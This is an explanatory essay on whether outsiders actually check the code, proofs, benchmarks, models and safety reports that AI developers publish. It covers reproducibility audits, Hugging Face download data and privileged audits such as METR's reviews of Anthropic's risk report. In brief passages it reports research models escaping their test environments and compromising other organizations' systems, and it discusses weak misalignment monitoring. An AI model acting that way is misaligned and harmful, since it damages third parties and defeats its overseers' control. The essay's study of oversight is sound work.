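# Do Public Artifacts Get Scrutinized When AI Developers Invite Checking?

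## What it means to invite checking

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often publish the material behind a result, such as code, data, logs or a proof, and invite outsiders to check it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so on 5 February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The article describes an experiment in which 16 AI agents (models that work on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code that could build a bootable version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor. Carlini also listed the compiler's weaknesses. It relied on GCC, a long-established compiler, for some steps, failed on some projects, and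 produced less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimizations switched off. Carlini then invited readers to check the work: "Download it, read through the code, and try it on your favorite C projects."

At least one well-qualified person took up the invitation. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift programming language, had published a review of the code by 22 February and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026).

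A public artifact is anything a developer releases that outsiders can inspect or run, such as the compiler. Published data, logs, benchmarks, proofs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) also count.

### The argument behind the invitation

Most people who hear about the compiler will never download it. The invitation still gives them a reason to believe in it, and the reasoning, spelled out, goes like this:

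1. The artifact is public.
2. Because it is public, someone will examine it.
3. Whoever examines it will find the errors.
4. Its makers will correct the errors that come to light.
5. So people can trust an artifact that nobody has faulted.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises and step 5 is the conclusion, which relies on an absence of complaints. That absence is stronger evidence the more likely a complaint would have been if something were wrong. Let $e$ be the chance that an artifact contains a serious error before anyone looks, and $q$ the chance that somebody finds and reports such an error if it exists. If nobody raises false alarms, the chance of a serious error after a period without complaints is $e(1-q)/(1-eq)$.

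A hypothetical example shows how much the meaning of outsiders' silence depends on $q$. If an artifact has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious error and outsiders would report 90 percent of such errors, then $q$ is 90 percent and their silence lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If outsiders examine only half of all artifacts and catch only half of the errors in those, then $q$ is 25 percent and their silence lowers the chance only to about 24 percent.

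Premise 4 fails when a developer ignores a report. The error is no longer secret, but people who saw the original and missed the complaint keep using the faulty artifact.

### Many eyes

Premises 2 to 4 have a well-known precursor in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux worked so well even though several thousand part-time programmers scattered around the world had written it. The answer, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who began Linux. A bug is shallow when the solution is obvious to somebody. Each additional user runs the program slightly differently and brings slightly different skills, which makes it more likely that someone has the right background for a given bug.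 Users hardly need to coordinate, so a thousand of them can look for bugs at once.

The slogan is stronger than Raymond's fuller wording of the law, which applies to "almost every problem", and only given a large enough base of testers and co-developers. The contributors had also selected themselves: they used the software, cared enough to learn how it worked, and sent in a plausible fix. Torvalds kept them interested by releasing new versions very fast, at times more than one a day, so that they could see their corrections take effect. Torvalds disputed Raymond's first version of the law, arguing that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it. He thought finding the problem was the harder part. If he was right, one of premises 3 and 4 can hold without the other even in a healthy project.

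Raymond's main evidence was Linux itself. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex, with that many people changing it, should at some point have collapsed under undiscovered bugs. This is decent evidence about Linux, which had an exceptional number of people who depended on it and could repair it. It is weaker evidence about the compiler that Carlini released. Carlini says it is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler, so few people have reason to use it for work, and Raymond's mechanism depends on users. A benchmark or a batch of proofs can likewise have many readers but none who would suffer from a mistake in it.

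### Public, checkable, checked, acted on

Premise 1 is the one people are least likely to question, since anyone can see whether a file is online. But people often say "it's public" when they mean something stronger. Four states need separate names, and each has an example from mathematics in the second half of 2026. Several involve Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

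- Public: outsiders can inspect or run what the developer released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of AI-written proofs on 6 October, includes an estimate that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Anyone can read the estimate, but no outsider could test it, because OpenAI had not released the model.
- Checkable: an outsider could confirm or refute the claim with the released material. In August OpenAI put out ten results with Lean proofs and full instructions for repeating the computer's checks; when noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* described them, peer review had yet to begin.
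- Checked: an outsider has in fact tested the claim, whatever the result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. They found nothing to correct, so the matter rests there.
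- Acted on: a finding has led to a fix, a retraction or a change in what people report. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its October release within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

An artifact counts as checked here if someone has examined it, whether or not it passed. In May 2025 users of Lean went through proofs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released with one of its models, and Rute (2025) reported that Lean had accepted at least three of them only because of a bug in its outer layer. In this sense, those proofs were checked as thoroughly as Alpöge's.

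The states apply to individual claims rather than whole artifacts, and a large artifact can contain claims in all four. OpenAI's October release held 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release after four days, when 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed, across the collection, that the formal statements matched the problems as mathematicians had posed them. Only ten results came with the prompts given to the model. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

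Anyone with a suitable computer can check whether the compiler builds Linux. Carlini also states that the agents had no internet access while they wrote it, but the finished source code cannot show whether that is true.

### How a SWE-bench task works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) tests whether a system can repair real programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the records of GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code.

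Suppose a user files an issue, as a problem report is called on GitHub, saying that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A programmer repairs the faulty function, adds a test for that date, and submits both as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Once the maintainers accept it, the record contains everything needed for an exam problem. The issue is the question, the code before the repair is the starting point, the programmer's repair is the reference answer, known as the gold patch, and the programmer's test is used to mark answers.

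Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the repair. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed before the repair and passed after it (a "fail-to-pass" test) and if the software installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks, or roughly one pull request in 40.

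The AI system receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It does not receive the gold patch or the tests that came with it. It must return its own patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. Gold patches average only 33 lines in fewer than two files, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to make the change.

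The patch then goes to a harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark's tasks and scores the result. SWE-bench's maintainers distribute theirs with Docker, a tool that gives every user the same computing environment. The harness applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether the program still does what it did before. If the patch applies and all the tests pass, the system has resolved the task. There is no partial credit, and the patch need not resemble the gold patch. The final score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, scored 1.96 percent. SWE-agent, which SWE-bench's maintainers describe as the first agent-based system for software engineering, later scored 12.47 percent.

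So a pass means that certain tests passed, which doesn't prove that the bug is gone. In 60 percent of the tasks, exactly one fail-to-pass test checks the fix. That test may be too lax, or it may require a detail missing from the issue. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests and vague issues among the problems that led to a revised version, SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders can look for such faults because the issues, gold patches and tests are on the open web, but this also means that a model may have been trained on the answers.

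An outsider needs the trajectory to see how an agent arrived at its patch, because the score does not show this. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent did during the attempt, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, and the edits it made and undid.

Rerunning a benchmark also takes money. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 open mathematical problems and released all the code, including the harness. The default budget is $300 per problem, so an outsider repeating one system's full run might have to spend $20,400, slightly more than the compiler cost to write.

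### Public checking and privileged audits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), published in April 2020, gave the fullest early treatment of whether outsiders can believe what AI developers say about their own systems. It called on developers to make "verifiable claims", which it defined as falsifiable statements for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely they are to be true. The term is broader than "checkable", because the evidence may come from an inspector or regulator with access to things the public never sees.

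They recommended ten mechanisms. Four concern institutions: third-party auditing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who report flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Three concern software: audit trails, research into how models work internally, and training methods that protect private data. The last three concern hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and funding for academics who lack the computing power to test companies' claims. Most of the ten give somebody the job, tools, money or access to check, and none consists of just putting an artifact online and waiting. This suggests that the group did not expect premise 2 to hold without such support. They added that verification would not be enough on its own, partly because some important claims cannot be verified.

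An audit is a systematic outside examination of an artifact for errors. Anyone can audit public material, but a privileged audit also uses material that the developer shows only to the auditor. Another group led by Miles Brundage made the case for privileged audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). They want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff, much as financial auditors see a company's books. They argue that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

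Auditors give up some of their freedom in return for this access. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point out that whoever controls access can in effect veto the scrutiny, and that a developer who picks and pays the auditors can press them to be lenient. They cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors had privileged access and failed to report the fraud. Brundage and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. They describe four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

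Once the files are public, no one controls who can check them. According to Torres, Andrew Sutherland of MIT independently compiled Alpöge's proof. Anyone who doubts Sutherland can compile it again. The developer exercises control earlier, by choosing what to release.

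## Whether a published claim can be tested from what is released

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can confirm each step of a proof written in Lean. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published the code of a web browser that its agents had written, but without a working build, so outsiders could read the code more easily than run it. The proofs and the browser code are equally public, but the proofs are easier to test. Most of what AI developers publish falls somewhere between the two, and several researchers have tried to measure how much of it an outsider could test.

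### Claims in developers' own documents

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury tested whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators, using only what the developer had released alongside each claim. The artifacts were the kind of disclosures companies publish to vouch for a model's performance, safety and reliability. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field reproducibility rubric and found that only 13 of the 61 (21 percent) were directly verifiable.

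Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, or a lack of access to the material it used. Suppose a company writes that its new model "rarely" gives dangerous advice and scores 85 percent on a coding benchmark. No result could contradict "rarely". An outsider who gets 79 percent on the benchmark can't tell whether the company's claim is false or whether the company allowed more attempts per task, wrote a different prompt or ran a different harness. If the company wrote the questions and hasn't released them, the outsider can't run the test at all. A few more sentences in the document would fix the vague wording and the missing details. Access is harder to fix because publishing the questions lets future models train on them. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures in the sample.

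Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21 percent figure deserves some caution. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 13 to 33 percent. Claims from the same document also tend to share its faults, which widens the range. Chaudhury also devised the rubric. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, applied a three-point scale to 412 claims from 68 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on the website Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a public evaluation project. Mahule rated 38.1 percent of the claims well supported and 20.1 percent unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the lowest share rated well supported, at 26.3 percent. "Well supported" is probably an easier standard to meet than "directly verifiable", so the two results are compatible.

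Neither study measured how many claims were false, and a claim that nobody can test may well be true. But even years without complaints are not evidence that it is true, because $q$, the chance that somebody reports an error, is zero for an uncheckable claim.

Some claims cannot be checked even when the developer releases the model. California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a trained model reveals little about whether such a summary is accurate. A model can memorize a text without reproducing it on request, so an outsider who fails to extract a book has not shown that the book was absent. Questioning the model also cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labeled it earned.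 If the developer releases a sample of the data, outsiders may be able to test whether that sample was used, but they can hardly test whether the developer left something else out. Shen and colleagues suggest that the push to verify such disclosures may have to come from data workers, vendors or consumers who know that a statement is wrong.

### Research software that outsiders tried to run

Researchers who publish their code give outsiders far more than most AI developers do. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tried to run 100 replication packages (the code, data and instructions behind a published study) from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Of ICSE's 1,372 research papers from 2015 to 2024, 1,085 linked to a package, 941 of those packages were still available, and 796 of the available packages contained something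 to execute. The team drew its 100 from these 796, in proportion to each year's output.

The first author, who has more than 12 years' experience as a developer, spent about 500 hours on the packages. The second spent another 150 hours on the 37 that the first could not run, and got one partly working. In the end, 40 packages ran in full, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all. Only 13 ran without changes.

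Of the 40 that ran in full, 14 reproduced their paper's results, 12 gave different results and two gave none. The other 12 produced output that the team could not check against the paper, mostly because it lacked instructions for interpreting it. Including time spent on failed attempts, each full reproduction took about 46 hours of skilled work. If the sample is representative, about one in twelve ICSE papers from that decade could be reproduced this way, although some of the papers may have had nothing to run.

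Of the 60 packages that failed wholly or partly, 55 had problems with the computing environment, usually because the authors had not said which operating system or hardware they used, and 42 had inadequate documentation. One package lacked a single option in a command, which produced a misleading error about division by zero that took five hours to diagnose. Age doesn't explain much of this, since 8 of 11 packages from 2021 ran in full, but only 7 of 22 from 2024, the most recent year, did. A conference's approval doesn't guarantee that a package works either. One package from 2023 had earned ICSE's badges for being available and reusable, but a user who tried it still hit critical errors.

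Packages with better documentation ran more often. About 86 percent ran when authors supplied all five items that Muttakin and colleagues look for: an overview, system requirements, installation steps, commands to run and a way to verify the output. Careful authors probably write better code as well, so documentation may not explain the whole difference.

A failed run does not show that a paper is wrong. The team generally gave up after four hours of troubleshooting if the documentation was poor, and a more persistent user might have got a few more packages to run. The study also contains an error that a reader can find without running anything. The abstract puts 17.5 percent of the working packages in the lowest category of effort, but the results section counts 11 of 40, which is 27.5 percent. This error does not affect the main counts.

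Chaudhury's rubric concerns the information that developers release. The ICSE packages suggest that some claims that pass the rubric would still fail when somebody tried to repeat the work. Maintainers of AI benchmarks can remove much of the trouble with setup by distributing the harness with its whole computing environment, as SWE-bench's do with Docker.

### Safety claims and withheld evidence

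Outsiders often have nothing they can run to test a safety claim. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got beyond their intended test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August article in *Science*, Holz credited the laboratories for reporting this but wrote that outside them "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened."

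Being unable to discover an incident is the most serious of these problems. People who distrust an account can ask for more evidence, but they can't ask about an incident they have never heard of. The public count of incidents therefore depends heavily on what the laboratories notice and choose to report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

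The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another such disclosure from that August. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it revealed that these had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone who tested only the products Anthropic sells to the public would not have found the gap.

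Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. Its section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Public readers can follow the argument but can't see all the evidence for it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked from the report's internal version, which was fuller than the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and only to a lesser degree because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".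 Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Whatever the motive, readers saw only a selection of the evidence, which left them with too favorable a view of the monitoring.

A second review found a subtler difference between the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The published sentence was consistent with the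 central estimate, but readers could not tell whether the underlying figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks were low, but judges it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A loss record that outsiders could analyze

OpenAI went the other way on 22 November 2026, when it published a series of measurements that AI companies usually keep to themselves. They concern pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this by the loss, also called log-perplexity. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for a passage of $N$ tokens the loss is

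$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published them anyway to promote loss as a shared measure on which developers could base safety standards.

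METR took two days to get another result from OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. They fitted two straight lines to the losses over time, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity ($e^L$) fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

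Because the data were public, other people could dispute this claim. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026) objected that METR had ignored a more mundane explanation. gw suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together in one model around March 2026. If so, the steep line reflects catching up and need not continue. gw did not claim to have proved this, but argued that METR should have ruled it out first.

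Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collected doubts about the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubted but could not rule out. OpenAI says that the sample of code is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if the company did not correct for the change, the switch may have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the recent fall look steeper. The factor of seven is sensitive to this because the earlier slope is so small. If the true earlier slope were 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the factor would drop to about 3.5.

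Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because recomputing even one point would require OpenAI's private code and the underlying model. The release lets them check METR's analysis, but they still have to take OpenAI's measurements on trust. The release still started a useful exchange. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. The next day, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered a hypothesis for why the loss bends in 2026 while broader measures of capability do not: models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

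### Inspectors with private access

OpenAI could accept the drawbacks of publishing 13 numbers, but it could hardly publish its security arrangements or the weights of an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues argue for privileged audits mainly because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because companies should not assess their own work. They propose that independent experts see the confidential material under secure conditions and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on. The METR reviews support this, since they revealed weaknesses that no reader of the public report could have found.

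Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They want the leading companies to reach the next level soon, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because a new model or a changed safeguard can make a sound conclusion misleading within days.

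The public then has to trust the auditor, whose work it often can't check either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's most thorough audit so far, in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this estimate on METR's word, whereas they can dispute METR's reading of OpenAI's loss record in detail.

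Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

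The October review is evidence against the harshest reading of this, because METR published unflattering conclusions that Anthropic could have vetoed. METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change during the company's review. But even an unused veto casts doubt, because the public can't know how many other reviews were never published. The November review had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

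Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so the financial rules would have changed little there. Gyges's point about revocable access would still apply until a law or binding contract took the decision about access away from the company.

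Cotra instead worries that talk of verification comes too early. In September 2026 she wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI were too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. This problem resembles Chaudhury's finding about ambiguous wording, and even an auditor with full access would face it. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning and learn which evaluators were good.

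### Tests that anyone could replay

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, has proposed a way to reduce that remaining need for trust. When a company publishes a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release) and test results, outsiders cannot confirm that the company tested the same model it sells, or that the test transcript is complete. The company might also change the model later and keep the name. Makers of other software can address this problem by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

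Tang would have developers take three steps:

1. Include a hash in the name of every model version they deploy, and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. Run the published safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran, and keep a complete record that nobody can alter.
3. Deposit an exact copy of the model with a third party, which releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once publicly available models exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks.

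Before the release, cryptographic proofs could show that particular answers came from the hashed model without exposing its weights. After the release, anyone could check that the model matches the hash and rerun the tests.

Part of this already works on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted test questions and model weights went into a sealed environment on Google's side. Only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers. This kept Google's weights and the institute's questions secret, but the public could not repeat the test.

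Tang's proposal has practical weaknesses. Large models often give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so exact replay requires a controlled and probably slower setup. A sealed record covers only the run made inside it, so a developer could rehearse elsewhere and record the best attempt. The full check also comes late, perhaps after millions of people have used the model, although a company that knows the check is coming has less reason to lie.

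Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that verifiability can undermine accountability. METR's October review illustrates one way this could happen. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, and an outsider who exactly repeats a test that misses a danger will also miss it.

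## How many released artifacts anyone examines

Nobody keeps a full count of how many released artifacts get examined. A website can count downloads, but not how many of the people downloading a file read the code or tested a claim. The evidence for premise 2, that someone will examine a public artifact, is therefore indirect, mostly downloads, "likes", discussion threads and researchers' own accounts of whether anyone reuses their code.

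### Downloads on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website where developers share AI models. By the end of November 2026 it held more than three million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Users had added about two million of these in the first ten months of the year, or roughly 6,600 a day.

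Most models get few downloads. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in the summer of 2026, while 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Downloads were already this concentrated when the site was much smaller. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examined 348,181 models in October 2023 and found that 71 percent had no downloads and 1 percent accounted for 99 percent of all downloads.

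*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) draws on the best data, the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads. This is hard to reconcile with the summer 2026 figures. If 14.4 percent of three million models have reached 200 downloads, that is about 430,000 models, half the number counted a year earlier, yet a model's lifetime downloads cannot fall. Unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of models in between, the two counts must define a download differently. Depending on the definition, between 55 and 86 percent of models have fewer than 200 downloads, and so hardly any users.

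Another discrepancy looks like a mistake. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most downloaded models for each of 265 weeks. Together, the lists contained 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, attributes the same percentage to the top 200 models. Someone probably mistook the length of one weekly list for the number of different models on all of them. The Open Source Initiative repeated the figure of 200 in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Both the study and the spring report are public, four of the study's authors worked at Hugging Face, and comparing the two numbers takes a few minutes. The error is minor, since 2,875 models are still only 0.15 percent of the total.

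### A download is not an inspection

Many downloads involve no human. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from bots and from software that fetches the same model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses.

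People who download a model usually want to use it, and they may never check how it behaves in unusual conditions. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 20 of the 45,688 text classifiers on Hugging Face. These models sort texts into categories such as praise and complaint. The team attacked them with small changes to the input, such as adding a character or replacing a word, and on average 52.7 percent of the attacks made the model give a wrong answer. To the team's knowledge, nobody had tested open models on the site this way before, although people had downloaded them in large numbers.

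Discussion threads are a closer proxy for scrutiny, since users can report faults there. In October 2023, according to Osborne and colleagues, 84 percent of models and 91 percent of datasets on Hugging Face had no discussions. Counting all the others as scrutinized would slightly overstate the amount of checking, because many threads contain only requests for help.

A like at least requires a person to click on something. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Learning From the Best*, 2026) collected data on every public model in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were about six months old or more and large enough to contain a real model, only 66,909, or 7 percent, had two or more likes. The most liked models also differ from the most downloaded ones. theCUBE Research reports that only one model was in the top 25 for both in 2026.

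### Why low counts can mislead

Download counts can also understate how much attention a model gets. Lambert and Brand point out that a company that downloads a model once and runs its own copy for a million customers may add only one download to the count. Copies obtained from other websites aren't counted.

A single reader may also be enough to check an artifact well, if that reader is an expert who reports what they find. Readers probably learned more about Carlini's compiler from Chris Lattner's review than they would have from a thousand people downloading it.

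If 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads, nearly everyone who downloads a model chooses one that many others have also chosen. Premise 2 could be false for most artifacts but true for most of those that people rely on. This concentration is the strongest argument for the premise, but the argument requires that some of those users inspect what they download, and the work on text classifiers suggests that all of them can fail to run an obvious test.

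Scrutiny of a popular model can also benefit models made from it, because they can inherit its faults. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and more than 170,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qin and colleagues found that 71.3 percent of the altered texts that fooled a parent model also fooled the model fine-tuned from it. But a parent model's good test results carry over less reliably, because fine-tuning usually made the classifiers easier to attack. Someone who uses a little-known variant of a well-tested model therefore still has reason to test the variant.

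### Research code and its readers

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) asked scientists who program what happens to their code. Of the 867 who answered, 682 publish code from their research at least sometimes, and about 47 percent do so most of the time or always. 35.6 percent said their own research group reuses their code most of the time or always, but only 9.5 percent said the same of scientists outside the group.

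Reuse gives other people a chance to notice problems, which is why O'Brien and colleagues asked about it. But someone can run a colleague's program for years without reading it. The 9.5 percent may also understate outside attention, because it leaves out people whose code outsiders reuse only occasionally and because authors don't hear about every user. The respondents were volunteers, almost all at American universities, and the largest group were graduate students, who may have had little time to attract users. The figure is a rough guide to this group and weak evidence about code from AI companies.

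Of the survey's 868 respondents, 191 were not familiar with any of four common safeguards: version control, testing, code review and continuous integration (software that reruns the tests after every change). Some research code may therefore be published unchecked, so that the first outsider to read it is also the first person to check it.

### Checks that leave no trace

Published audits are a poor guide to how much checking goes on, because people are more likely to publish and share an audit that found something. Suppose there are 1,000 benchmarks and outsiders audit 100 of them. They find serious flaws in 20 and publish 18 of those audits, but publish only 8 of the 80 audits that found no serious flaws. A reader of the literature sees 26 audits, 69 percent of which found serious flaws. The true rate among the audited benchmarks is 20 percent, and the literature contains nothing about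 the 900 benchmarks that outsiders didn't audit.

Those 26 audits cover only benchmarks that somebody had a reason to audit, so they are not evidence that most benchmarks are broken or that outsiders examine most benchmarks. For the same reason, the share of flawed tasks found in any one of them may not be typical of other benchmarks.

Checks that find no errors do get attention when the claim is famous enough, as when volunteers certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But someone who spends a weekend confirming that an obscure dataset is sound has nothing that a journal would want to print. The next careful user may repeat the work, or skip it on the assumption that somebody else has done it.

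The artifacts that people examine also differ from the rest. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer descriptions and more code examples than unpopular ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no description. If users prefer well-documented models, the ones they examine are probably better than average. But auditors looking for faults have good reason to start with whatever looks suspicious. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

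### What a sound estimate would need

A sound estimate would start with a random sample of artifacts, chosen on the day of their release, before anyone knows which will become popular. Researchers would follow each one for perhaps two years, record every public sign that someone had tested it, and ask its makers about private reports. They would also have to add extra popular artifacts, because a random sample of 1,000 Hugging Face models would include only about 15 from the 1.5 percent that receive nearly all the downloads.

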